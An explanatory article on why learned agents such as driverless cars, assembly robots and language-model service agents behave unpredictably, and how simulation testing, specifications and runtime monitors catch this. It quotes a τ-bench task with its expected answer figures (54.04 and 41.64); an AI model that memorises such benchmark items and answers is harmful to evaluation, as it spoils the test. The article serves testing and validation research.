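# Unpredictable Runtime Behaviour of Autonomous Agents and How to Test for It in Simulation

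## What is tested, and how a simulated test works

A learned agent chooses its actions by a rule fitted to data or rewards, whereas older machines follow rules that a programmer wrote. Self-driving cars, some of the robots that work beside people, and language models that operate other software are learned agents. Their runtime behaviour, meaning what they do while operating, can differ from what their design or training score suggests. The difference matters most in settings shared with people, who can be harmed and who also change their behaviour when a machine is nearby. Developers therefore test these agents in simulated situations before release and keep checking them afterwards.

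### Three agents

The most familiar case is the driverless taxi. Waymo, which Alphabet owns, had expanded its driverless ride service to 14 cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large model that takes in camera, radar and lidar (laser ranging) signals, predicts what other road users will do and generates a path for the car. Instead of writing out the car's response to each situation, engineers train the model, partly by reinforcement learning: it drives in a simulator and receives rewards or penalties for its actions.

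*Intelligent Agent-Based Stimulation for Testing Robotic Software in Human-Robot Interactions* (Araiza-Illan, Pipe and Eder, 2016) describes a robot that works at closer quarters, helping a person assemble a table. It has a humanoid torso and two arms. The person asks aloud for a table leg, and the robot fetches one and holds it out. It should let go only if three sensors show that the person is ready. One tracks whether the person's head is turned towards the leg, one whether a hand is on it, and one whether somebody is pulling it. Programmers wrote the robot's control code by hand, so it is not a learned agent in the strict sense, but the task and its dangers would be the same for a robot that had learned when to let go.

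The third agent handles customer requests for a shop or an airline. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests language models in this role. The agent converses with the customer and calls tools, which are small programs that do things like look up an order or issue a refund. It must also follow a written policy. In the shop, for instance, a customer may return or exchange items from a delivered order only once.

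### What "unpredictable" means

Engineers use the word for at least three different things, and each calls for a different kind of test.

Sometimes the same input gives different outputs. A language model picks its words by sampling from probabilities, so two customers with identical requests can get different treatment. Some robots also use randomness to plan. *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* (Koopman and Wagner, 2016) describes a planner that generates random routes and keeps the best one. A tester who controls the random number generator may be able to repeat that component's behaviour. But a whole vehicle is generally sensitive to its starting conditions, and Koopman and Wagner warn that repeating its behaviour exactly can be essentially impossible. A tester can instead run the same situation many times and count how often each outcome occurs.

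An agent that always produces the same output for a given input can also surprise people if nobody has worked out what that output will be. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) note in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* that analysts can prove some properties of small neural networks from their internal weights, but that networks with millions or billions of parameters are generally too large for this. Testers then treat the agent as a black box, supplying inputs and observing outputs without analysing its internals. Because repeating a run would only produce the same output, they need runs that differ from one another to find this kind of surprise.

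An agent's behaviour can also change because people respond to it. A taxi slows near a kerb, a pedestrian takes this as an invitation and steps out, and the taxi has to brake hard. Neither did anything odd, and the hard braking resulted from their interaction. This kind of setting is called a closed loop because the agent's actions change what it and the people around it meet next. A tester who presents situations one at a time from a fixed list will never see this, since what the agent meets at the fifth second depends on what it did in the first four.

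### One test, step by step

In *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development*, Sifakis and Harel (2022) divide a simulated test into three programs. A simulator tracks the state of the world, a scenario generator directs events, and a monitor checks the resulting run. A test in which a pedestrian may step in front of a car uses all three.

A test begins with a scenario, which is a starting situation and the rules by which it may unfold. *An Agency-Directed Approach to Test Generation for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues, 2019) uses a straight road, 99 m long, with two lanes 6 m wide and a pavement on either side. A car enters the left-hand lane at 9 m/s (about 20 miles per hour) and needs 12 m to stop. A pedestrian who walks at 1.4 m/s waits on the left-hand pavement. The car never brakes or turns, because the study compared ways of getting pedestrians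 into its path. The same scenario can test a learned driver if that driver controls the car.

That driver is the system under test, the agent whose behaviour the test should judge. The pedestrian is a test agent: a simulated person, vehicle or user that acts on the system under test. She needs a rule of her own. The crudest is to cross at a random moment. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AETHER*, use a more lifelike one, in which the probability that a pedestrian near the kerb steps out within a short time Δt is

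1 − exp(−λ Δt)

The rate λ depends on the gap to the most critical approaching vehicle, whether that vehicle is yielding, how long she has waited, her walking speed, her distance from the kerb, and whether there is a marked crossing. Li and colleagues fitted the weights of these factors to recordings of pedestrians, except the weight for yielding, which they assumed because the recordings rarely showed vehicles yielding. If λ is 0.2 per second, the chance that she steps out in the next second is 18%. If the car slows and λ rises to 1, the chance is 63%. Her rule uses only the current state of the vehicles, delayed by a reaction time, and never the car's future path. A test agent with access to that path could dodge or hit the car in ways no real pedestrian could. For simplicity, the example assumes that she walks straight across once she has stepped out.

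Next the clock runs. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ReactSim-Bench*, write a clock step as two updates from the same past:

car(t+1) = p(map, history up to t)
others(t+1) = q(map, history up to t)

Here p is the driver under test and q is the program that moves everyone else. After both have moved, the simulator advances the clock and adds the new state to the history. If the time step is too long, a car and a pedestrian can pass through each other between steps. Chance and colleagues use a step of one second, in which the car covers 9 m. The driving data of Zhang and colleagues has ten steps per second, so a car at the same speed covers 0.9 m per step.

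The sequence of states is the trace. An invented run, with the pedestrian 50 m down the road and a driver that brakes gently, might leave this one:

| Clock (s) | Car's position (m) | Car's speed (m/s) | Pedestrian | Gap along the lane (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9 | on the pavement | 50 |
| 1 | 9 | 9 | on the pavement | 41 |
| 2 | 18 | 9 | on the pavement | 32 |
| 3 | 27 | 9 | steps into the lane | 23 |
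| 4 | 34.5 | 6 | crossing the lane | 15.5 |
| 5 | 39 | 3 | crossing the lane | 11 |
| 6 | 40.5 | 0 | crossing the lane | 9.5 |

To judge the trace, a tester needs a specification, a checkable statement of what the system under test must or must not do. "Drive safely near pedestrians" will not do, since no program can evaluate it. The following will:

*At every clock step the car's speed is at most 9 m/s. If the pedestrian enters the car's lane more than 12 m ahead of its front bumper, then at every later step either the car is standing still or its distance from her is greater than zero.*

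Corso and colleagues recommend temporal logic for such statements, a notation with operators like "always" and "eventually". With v for speed, g for the gap along the lane and d for the distance between car and pedestrian, the specification becomes:

always (v ≤ 9) and always (if she enters the lane with g > 12, then always (v = 0 or d > 0))

Each clause closes a loophole or settles a question of blame. Without the speed limit, a driver could speed and then blame a collision on having no room to stop. The exemption for a stationary car covers a pedestrian who walks into it, and Li and colleagues likewise do not count a collision against a stationary car. The 12 m threshold leaves out collisions that braking from 9 m/s could not prevent, which Chance and colleagues also exclude. It also excuses a driver that fails to slow down for somebody hovering at the kerb, though a driving examiner might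 fault this. A car that never moves satisfies the whole statement, so testers also require progress, for example that the car reach the end of the road within 30 seconds of the roadway being clear.

The monitor compares the trace with the specification and returns a verdict. In the run above, the pedestrian stepped out 23 m ahead and the car stopped 9.5 m short of her, so it passed. A failure is a run that violates the specification. If she had stayed on the pavement, the car would also have passed, but the run would not have tested its braking. For this reason, Chance and colleagues call a test "successful" when the pedestrian enters a zone from 12 to 21 m ahead of the car, whatever the car does next. A verdict can also include a margin, which Corso and colleagues call robustness. It is large when the run stayed far from a violation and small after a near miss, and a negative value means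 the run violated the specification.

### The same parts in a workshop and a conversation

For the table-building robot, the test agent is a simulated co-worker who asks for legs, looks at them or looks away. Araiza-Illan and colleagues check four requirements with monitors that run alongside the robot's code. The robot must release the leg if all three sensors indicate readiness, and must hold on if any of them does not. It must not close its hand when the person's hand is too close, and its joints must turn slower than 0.25 radians per second. The two release rules refer to sensor readings, which can be wrong when the leg wobbles or something blocks the view, so a robot can obey both rules and still let go of a leg that nobody is holding.

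In the customer-service test, a user simulator takes the place of the pedestrian. It is a language model that plays the human customer or colleague in a test of another agent, and simulated time advances one step with each message or tool call. In one task from Yao and colleagues, the user simulator plays Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she prefers whichever saves the most money, and she wants to hear both amounts. The simulator's instructions also describe her as "in debt and sad today, but very brief." The agent has no access to these instructions, and the user simulator has no access to the agent's tool calls.

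The specification requires that, at the end of the run, the shop's database shows the return of the bottle and no other change, and that the agent's messages contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64. The conversation may take any route. Yao and colleagues concede that this check is incomplete, because an agent that issues the refund without asking Davis to confirm it breaks the shop's policy but still passes. *τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025) gives tools to the simulated customer as well, so that both sides can change a shared environment and the agent has to guide the customer's actions.

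### Replayed people and people who react

The easiest way to populate a simulated road is to replay a recording of a real one. In the strictest form, open-loop replay, the agent receives recorded sensor data from start to finish. Its decisions do not move its own car, and the tester only compares them with the recorded driver's. *DriveE2E* (2025) describes a hybrid in which the tested car moves and receives newly generated views, while all other road users follow their recorded tracks. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) uses "open-loop" for replay in general and likens it to stepping into a video whose traffic is "completely indifferent to your actions."

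Because recorded road users don't react to the car under test, replay can both report false collisions and miss real dangers. For example, a car in the recording might pass at 9 m/s, with a pedestrian crossing just behind it. If the driver under test is more cautious and slows to 5 m/s, the recorded pedestrian still sets off at the same second and walks into the car. The monitor logs a collision that a pedestrian who was looking would have avoided. If the recorded pedestrian instead waited for the fast car to pass, she will wait for the slow one too, and the tester never learns that slowing down can lead people to step into the road. Zhang and colleagues point out that replay is exactly right only when the tested car repeats the recorded drive, in which case there is little left to test.

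Closed-loop simulation recomputes the world after each action. It has to update both what the agent senses and what other people do. In *NVIDIA OmniDreams*, a model that generates driving scenes, the car's actions update the simulated state, which shapes the next images. Waymo (2026) describes a simulator that can start from a recorded drive and then depart from it, so engineers can ask what would have happened if the car had gone ahead instead of yielding.

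Replay still has defenders. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) trains with reactive road users but tests with replayed ones, because reactive ones would make it hard to separate the car's performance from the errors of the model that moves them. Replay is also repeatable, and *DriveE2E* lists unstable or unrealistic reactions among the drawbacks of reactive road users. The objection is fair, because every closed-loop result depends partly on the quality of the test agents. But when a pedestrian may or may not step out, the test must show how she responds to the car, and a recording contains only her response to a different car.

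### From one run to many

A verdict covers one run, but testers want to know about all the runs that could occur. Corso and colleagues describe each run by a list x of disturbances, here when the pedestrian sets off and how fast she walks. The simulator turns x into a trace f(x). Falsification is the search for any run that ends in failure, meaning an x whose trace violates the specification. Failure probability is the chance that a run drawn from a stated distribution of situations ends in failure. It depends on that distribution, so the same driver has different failure probabilities on a street where one waiting pedestrian in ten steps out and on a street where one in a thousand does. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, treats falsification, failure probability estimation and runtime monitoring in a single framework.

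Coverage is the share of a defined list of situations or behaviours that a set of tests has exercised. For ordinary software, the list can be the lines of the program. Sifakis and Harel see no obvious equivalent for an autonomous system, because nobody has a complete list of the requirements and situations it will face. A coverage figure is therefore only as informative as the list it is based on. All these quantities describe simulated runs, and the difference between an agent's performance in simulation and in the world is called the sim-to-real gap. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) examines this gap for user simulators by replacing the simulator with human customers and keeping the agent and scoring the same.

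### Before release and during operation

Before release, a tester can repeat a simulated crash many times, changing one detail between runs. In operation, each situation occurs only once and failures are real, so developers can only record behaviour and learn from it, or intervene. Waymo takes the first approach, using an automatic critic to flag poor driving in the fleet's records. Engineers turn the flagged events into training data, test the revised driver in simulation and then release it. Each release puts a somewhat different agent on the road, so a test result applies only to the version tested.

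A runtime monitor is a program that watches a working agent and intervenes by raising an alarm or triggering a fallback. In the design that Sifakis and Harel describe, a trusted monitor checks the output of an untrusted system, such as a neural network, and switches control to a simpler trusted system that maintains safety if it detects a violation. Waymo's cars have a similar layer, which checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic law. The monitor in a simulated test may report a collision after it has happened, but a runtime monitor has to act early enough to prevent it. At 9 m/s, an alarm that sounds when the pedestrian is 8 m away comes 4 m too late.

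Waymo also argues that driving without a human in the car reveals situations that simulation might miss. The company has a commercial interest in making this argument, but it is sound, because a simulator can produce only what its design or training data allows.

### Kinds of evidence

Evidence about unpredictable behaviour and how to test for it comes from several kinds of study. A mathematical argument can establish that some surprise must be possible, or that a given number of tests cannot rule it out, for every agent that meets the argument's assumptions. It does not show how often real agents meet those assumptions. Laboratory experiments can isolate a cause, for instance by giving the same agent a familiar partner and then an unfamiliar one, but the tasks are small and artificial. Simulation experiments can compare testing methods over thousands of runs and can prove that a failure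 exists in the simulator. Researchers need studies that run the same situation in simulation and on real streets to find out whether the failure also exists there, and the results apply most directly to the places and people studied.

Records and investigations of agents in service cover real harm and surprises, but they depend on what somebody noticed and reported, and they rarely show what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Trials of runtime monitors can measure how many failures a monitor detects, how early it raises the alarm and how often it gives false alarms. However, a monitor that has detected every failure so far may still lack a rule for the next one.

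## Theoretical reasons why a learned agent can surprise its designers

An agent learns from recorded or simulated situations, and its validation score measures its performance on other situations from the same source. Once deployed, it can encounter different situations. Theorists have identified several ways this happens even when training went well, though each argument depends on assumptions that some real agents do not meet.

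### Mistakes that lead to unfamiliar situations

Many agents learn by imitation. Engineers record an expert, such as a careful human driver, and train the agent to predict what the expert would do at each moment. Learning theory normally assumes that training and test situations come from the same distribution. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) points out that this assumption fails in a closed loop, where the agent's actions affect what it observes next. A car that drifts half a metre towards the kerb sees a view of the road that is missing from a careful driver's recordings. It is then more likely to make another mistake, which takes it further from the situations in its training data.

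Suppose that a task has T steps, that each step costs between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible), and that the agent departs from the expert's choice with probability e per step, averaged over the situations the expert meets. Ross and Bagnell proved that

agent's expected cost ≤ expert's expected cost + eT²

With e = 0.001 and T = 100, the extra cost can reach 0.001 × 100² = 10, equal to the cost of ten completely wrong steps. If each mistake affected only the step where it occurred, the extra cost would be eT = 0.1.

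*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains the square informally. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is e(1 − e)^(t−1), and an agent that never recovers incurs a cost on each of the remaining T − t + 1 steps. With the numbers above, the expected cost over all steps is about 4.9. It reaches the full 10 only if mistakes are spread less evenly. Since e is an average, a value of 0.001 over 100 steps allows a 10% chance of a mistake at the first step and none later. If that mistake ruins all 100 steps, the expected cost is 10, even though 90% of runs are perfect.

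Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger. The agent acts, the expert supplies the right action for every situation the agent reached, and engineers retrain the agent with these examples added to the training data. If the agent then errs with probability e in the situations it reaches itself, the extra cost over T steps is at most ueT, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With eT = 0.1, the bound is 0.1 if u = 1, and 0.5 if recovering from a mistake can add five steps' worth of cost (u = 5).

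The worst case therefore does not arise when mistakes are easy to undo and the agent has learned how. For example, a car near the kerb can steer back. If a mistake is irreversible, u can be as large as T, and the bound returns to 10 however the agent was trained. The improvement from 10 to 0.1 also assumes that e stays at 0.001, but the agent may face harder situations than the expert did, which would increase e.

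Later work has shown that the growth with T depends on what the agent imitates. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 result that pure imitation need not get worse with length if the agent can represent the expert's behaviour, the total reward has a fixed ceiling, and training uses the logarithmic loss. This loss penalises the agent more heavily the lower the probability it assigned to the expert's action. Developers commonly train language models with this loss.

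Sriraman and colleagues then show how much this depends on a faultless expert. Suppose noise replaces the expert's action with probability η at each step. A learner with only recordings may then need a number of demonstrations that grows like (1 − η)^(−T) to match the faultless expert. At η = 0.05, every additional 100 steps multiplies that number by about 169. If the same noisy expert instead responds to situations the learner reaches, the number grows no faster than T². The exponential figure is a worst case, but the method that used situations the learner reached also did better in the paper's experiments with noisy teachers, on modular addition and mathematical word problems.

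This problem is worse for robots, because a steering angle or a joint speed can take any value in a range. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that an imitating policy's error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a stable system, where the effect of a disturbance dies out quickly. The proof uses two systems, each with its own expert, and recordings that do not reveal which system the learner faces. A policy that closely copies one system's expert stabilises that system but destabilises the other. In the paper's simulation of such a system, taking no action led to larger errors than the learned policies at first, but smaller errors than any of them by the end.

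The proof covers agents whose action varies smoothly with the current situation, apart from random noise of a fixed kind. Simchowitz and colleagues found that agents can avoid exponential growth in errors if they commit to several actions at a time (action chunking) or are trained on sufficiently varied demonstrations. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) reports that a policy that makes as many decisions as one without chunking, but bases them on past states, reduces compounding as much as chunking does. This casts doubt on the common explanation that chunking works because it leaves fewer decisions to get wrong. Simchowitz and colleagues also proved that when the system itself is unstable, no method that learns from recordings alone can avoid exponential growth.

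Errors also compound in language-model agents. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, a task of t steps succeeds with probability p^t. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives from this that the longest task with an even chance of success has about ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps, which is 69 for p = 0.99 and 693 for p = 0.999. The paper then tests whether steps are independent by having models keep a running sum of numbers looked up in a list, with some of the earlier answers in the conversation replaced by wrong ones. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. The same effect appeared in larger models, but models that reason at length before answering largely avoided it.

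In practical work, an error can be harder to see than a wrong sum. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes agents that leave out a filter early and build every later step on the faulty table, so the result is internally consistent but wrong. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long tasks, treats the assumption that errors are independent as a useful baseline, though the evidence does not confirm it. Runs tend either to go well or to fail badly, and nobody can yet reliably predict which. An average score is a poor guide to such an agent, because an average loss of 10 steps may mean that one run in ten is worthless.

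### Models with equal scores and different behaviour

An agent can also fail in an unfamiliar situation even if it has never made a mistake before. Suppose everybody in the training recordings crosses the road at a marked crossing. One driving agent learns to brake for people in the road, and another learns to brake for people on white stripes. They act identically in every recording, including those held out for validation, but the second agent will not brake for somebody who steps out between two parked cars. A million more recordings from the same streets would not reveal this difference, because a score measures only how the agents behave in the recorded situations.

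*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models with about the same score on held-out data. The model the engineers get then depends on arbitrary details such as the random seed, the number that fixes the initial weights and the order of the training data.

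Their simplest example is an epidemic. In a standard model, β is the rate at which an infected person infects others and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early on, cases grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early data determine only this difference. β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 1.2 with D = 1 both give growth of 0.2 per day and fit the early weeks equally well. But the share of the population infected at the peak is about 30% for the first pair and 1.5% for the second.

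D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same effect in working systems. They trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. The classifiers scored 75.9% on average, with a spread of about 0.1 percentage points. The team then applied stress tests, which probe behaviour that ordinary validation leaves out, to these classifiers and to models for medical images, text and health records. They found signs of underspecification in every application. In genetics, they built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure that performed about equally well on British patients. The predictors' ranking on British patients was only weakly correlated with their ranking on other patients (0.135, where 1 would mean the same order).

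Underspecification differs from the problem of misleading data in that retraining can remove one defect and introduce another. As an example of misleading data, D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious spots. Retraining would probably reproduce that defect, because the ink improves the classifier's score.

Recent results are mixed on how much models with equal scores differ in practice. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) compares how often fine-tuned language models give unsafe responses in the kind of situation used for training and in other situations. A formula fitted to some models predicted other models' rates outside the training situations fairly well, with a median R² of 0.67 over 50 tests (1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average). In seven tests it did worse than guessing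 the average. Behaviour in familiar situations therefore often helps predict behaviour in unfamiliar ones, but a tester cannot know in advance whether a particular agent is an exception.

By contrast, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that changing only the seed moved a language model's benchmark result about twice as much as the usual sampling error of 3.4 percentage points. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) includes this kind of variation in the statistics for medical imaging and finds that stronger evidence is then needed to claim that one model beats another. Engineers can detect the differences in both papers by training several versions and comparing their ordinary scores, but the two drivers described above would still score the same.

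### People who adapt to the agent

The discussion so far has assumed a fixed environment, but people's responses to an agent can make its training data obsolete. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) analyses such responses using a game between a pedestrian who wants to cross and an approaching car. The payoffs below are illustrative. Each cell lists the pedestrian's payoff first and the car's second, and −1 stands for a short delay.

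| | Car yields | Car drives on |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses | 0, −1 | −100, −20 |
| Pedestrian waits | −1, −1 | −1, 0 |

A pedestrian and a driver who meet at a crossing are playing the game of chicken, in which each side would like the other to give way and both lose heavily if neither does. Suppose that a collision has a payoff of −100 for the pedestrian, waiting has a payoff of −1, and 2% of human drivers fail to stop because they are drunk, distracted or in a hurry. Crossing then has an expected payoff of −100 × 0.02 = −2, so the pedestrian waits. If a driverless car always yields, crossing has a payoff of 0, so the pedestrian crosses every time. An agent trained on recordings of human traffic would have learned that people at the kerb mostly stay there, but its own caution would lead them to cross.

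The argument depends on pedestrians knowing whether an approaching car is driverless, which The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self Driving Cars Into Traffic Jam Hell* also reports as a condition in Millard-Ball's paper. If they can't tell, the risk varies with the share of driverless cars. With the numbers above, crossing becomes worthwhile once more than half of the cars are driverless, because the average chance of meeting a driver who fails to stop then falls below 1%. The change would be more gradual among real pedestrians, who differ in patience and nerve, but a trial with a few cars could still miss it.

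It also requires people to respond to incentives roughly as the game assumes. Kalantari, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Driver-Pedestrian Interactions at Unsignalized Crossings Are Not in Line With the Nash Equilibrium*, found that drivers and pedestrians do not follow the standard solution, the Nash equilibrium, in which neither side gains by changing its strategy alone. This undermines precise predictions from such games. But the direction of Millard-Ball's prediction requires only that some people will cross more readily when they are sure that the car will stop.

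In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) tested a version of the game of chicken with 27 people, who each crossed 20 times in front of a real self-driving vehicle. In this version, car and pedestrian repeatedly choose between slow and fast as they approach each other, and each becomes more likely to yield as the gap closes. The pedestrians' behaviour fitted this pattern closely, though the car moved at only 0.2 m/s and they had to take tiny steps. The best fit implied that they would accept a "crash" to save just three seconds, perhaps because they were really trying to avoid an uncomfortably close pass. An operator on board, there to stop the vehicle in an emergency, did so three times. All the pedestrians involved said that they had been testing the operator on purpose and would have been less aggressive without that safeguard.

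To stop pedestrians from exploiting a cautious car, Soni and Fox let the car keep a small chance of not yielding. This may restore the incentive to wait, but it also makes the car deliberately random. *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport* (2025) examines the opposite danger. In its crossing game, it is an equilibrium for the car to keep its speed while a family waits, but even a small chance that the family crosses carelessly makes keeping speed a disastrous choice. In the table above, driving on stops being worthwhile once the pedestrian crosses more than one time in twenty.

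Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, generalise the point beyond traffic. They call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome it was meant to predict. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) gives the example of a lender that charges people more interest because they look likely to default, which makes them likelier to default. In ordinary learning theory, the data come from a fixed distribution. Here they come from D(θ), the distribution that arises once a model with parameters θ is in use, so the quantity that matters is

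performative risk of θ = expected loss of θ on data from D(θ)

A validation score measures the loss on data from before release. The usual remedy is to retrain on newer data, but whether this works depends on how strongly people respond to the agent. Suppose a car expects a share θ of waiting pedestrians to step out, and a higher θ makes it more cautious, so that the true share becomes 0.1 + 0.5θ. A model fitted to human traffic starts with θ at 10%. The true share is 15% after release and 17.5% after one round of retraining, and it settles at 20%. If people respond more strongly, say by 0.1 + 1.2θ, the share is 22% after release and rises to 36%, 54%, 74% and 99% with successive rounds of retraining, until almost everybody steps out.

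Even the settled case is good only in a limited sense, because the predictions are accurate again but twice as many people step into the road as before. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) surveys methods that aim for good results under the distribution a model will cause, rather than the one it was trained on. To use these methods before release, developers need some idea of how people will react, and a simulated pedestrian has to reproduce those reactions accurately.

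Some agents keep learning while they work. Schumann and Taramarcaz observe in *Towards Systematic Testing of Complex Interacting Systems* that such an agent's behaviour depends on its entire history of inputs and outputs. Its designers cannot know that history in advance, and two copies that start out identical may treat the same customer differently a month later.

### Sensible parts that combine badly

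An agent's components can also interact in ways that surprise its designers, even when the people around it behave as before. For example, a self-driving car may meet an obstacle in the middle of its lane. One component plans a path around the left side and outputs a shift of 1.5 m left, while another plans a path around the right side and outputs a shift of 1.5 m right. A third component averages the two outputs, which works well when they differ by a few centimetres. Here the average is zero, so the car drives straight into the obstacle. Each planner proposed a safe path and the averaging worked as designed, so testing each component separately would not reveal the problem.

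Software engineers call it a feature interaction when one feature changes how another behaves. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (2021) gives the classic example of a telephone system in which call waiting and call forwarding both respond to a call on a busy line. The two features were developed separately, and neither specification covered the other. Driverless cars that failed to stop for school buses are a real case of interacting components.

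Learned components make such conflicts harder to find in advance. Engineers can compare two written specifications and look for a clash, but a learned component is often specified only by a training set and a score. Components can also come to depend on one another's errors. Suppose a distance sensor reads 2 m too short and the braking component is trained on its readings. The braking component learns to brake when the reading is 10 m, because the true distance is then 12 m, just enough to stop. If engineers correct the sensor but don't retrain the braking component, the car brakes 2 m too late.

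How often components conflict depends on the design. Components that never influence the same action are unlikely to conflict, and a single network trained from sensors to steering has fewer boundaries between parts written by different teams. However, such a network rarely works alone. Waymo's driver, for example, passes its planned path to a separate layer of checks.

### Whether better agents surprise less

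As agents improve, their error rate e falls, so compounding error should cause fewer surprises on a task of fixed length. But people give better agents longer tasks. If e falls tenfold to 0.0001 and the task length T rises tenfold to 1,000, an agent that recovers from its mistakes is no worse off, because eT stays at 0.1. An agent that cannot recover may waste 100 steps instead of 10, because eT² rises tenfold.

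Even on a fixed task, a model can remain underspecified as its score improves. A higher score rules out models that do badly in familiar situations, but separating models that differ elsewhere requires more varied data or additional constraints. D'Amour and colleagues add that a network with more parameters than data points is inherently underspecified, so greater size does not solve the problem by itself. As models grow, their remaining errors may also become less consistent. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) divides a model's error into bias, the tendency to make the same mistake every time, and variance, the tendency to make different ones. In a synthetic environment, variance came to dominate as models grew. A tester would then see fewer failures, but each would be less useful for predicting the next.

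An agent's good performance can make mutual adaptation worse. The more reliably a car yields, the safer it is to step in front of it, and the further pedestrians may move from the behaviour in the car's training data. The number of possible interactions between components also grows quickly as agents gain abilities. Ten components form 45 pairs, and 20 form 190. Most pairs will be harmless, but engineers who test each component separately won't have tested any of these pairs.

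## Experiments with unfamiliar partners and repeated runs

Experimenters can measure how an agent surprises people by giving the same agent a different partner, or by running the same task again with nothing changed. Any difference in results must come from the new partner in the first design, and from randomness in the agent or its surroundings in the second.

### Cooks trained with their own copies

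*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known experiment with unfamiliar partners, which uses a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a small kitchen laid out on a grid. They place three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it. Both receive 20 points per delivery, so they have no reason to compete.

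Some agents learned by self-play, practising with copies of themselves. Others practised with a changing population of similar agents. A third group practised with a simulated person, which Carroll and colleagues built from recordings of people playing together. They recorded about 16 games in each of five kitchens, then used half of the recordings to build this simulated person and the other half to build a second one for testing.

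The self-play agents scored very well with their own copies but much worse with the simulated person used for testing. Part of this drop was unavoidable because people play more slowly than the agents. To see how much of it was unavoidable, the team trained another agent directly with the simulated person. That agent scored far higher with this partner than the self-play agents did, so slowness alone could not explain the drop.

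Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people online. Each person played all five kitchens with one type of agent, for 400 time steps per kitchen. Agents that had practised with a simulated person scored significantly higher overall than both other types. They led in three kitchens and roughly tied with the best alternative in the other two. The advantage was smaller than in simulation, perhaps because real people worked out the agents' habits and adapted to them.

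Some of these habits were easy to see. In a ring-shaped kitchen, self-play agents usually acted as if everyone would move in the same direction, either clockwise or anticlockwise. People had no such preference, so the agent and the person kept colliding until the person gave way. In another kitchen, the agent used only the top pot and waited there for soup while the person filled the bottom one. Neither habit had hurt performance in training, because the agent's partner was a copy of itself with the same habit.

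Self-play had nevertheless produced agents that beat human experts at Go and StarCraft. Carroll and colleagues explain the difference with two small games. The first is a contest, in which an agent that plans for a perfect opponent expects 3 points and gets 7 if the opponent makes a mistake. In the second, a shared task, an agent that plans for a perfect partner expects 8 points but gets only 1 if the partner makes a mistake.

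### How far the gap has closed

Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation for their result. The simulated person behaved more erratically than a self-play agent, so its partners may have benefited from seeing more varied situations, whether or not the simulation resembled a human. They thought this unlikely, but suggested training one agent on many kitchens to find out how much variety alone would help.

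Much of the later work has trained agents with more varied partners. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained an agent called CoMeDi with partners that follow different conventions, such as which way to move around the ring-shaped kitchen. In a study with 25 people, CoMeDi scored higher in that kitchen than the 3.25 that people averaged with an expert human partner. The result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045).

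Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) varied both the partners and the surroundings in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*. They first used a simple game with two goals, in which two agents score only if both go to the same goal and stay there. All the training methods did well with familiar partners and goal positions. Agents trained on one set of positions failed when the goals moved, even if they had practised with many partners. An agent trained by self-play on many sets of positions coped with new positions but did worse with a new partner. When both the positions and the partner were new, it scored about half as much as an agent trained with varied partners and positions.

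The team then tested the combined method in Overcooked. The agent practised in randomly generated kitchens with six partners, each at an early, a middle and a late stage of training. In the ring-shaped kitchen, some of these partners went clockwise and others anticlockwise, so the agent had to cope with both. Afterwards, 73 people played with the agent and five others in random order, for 200 time steps each, in two kitchens that the agent had not trained in. It scored significantly higher than all five, although four of them had trained in those kitchens. The participants also found it more adaptable and less frustrating.

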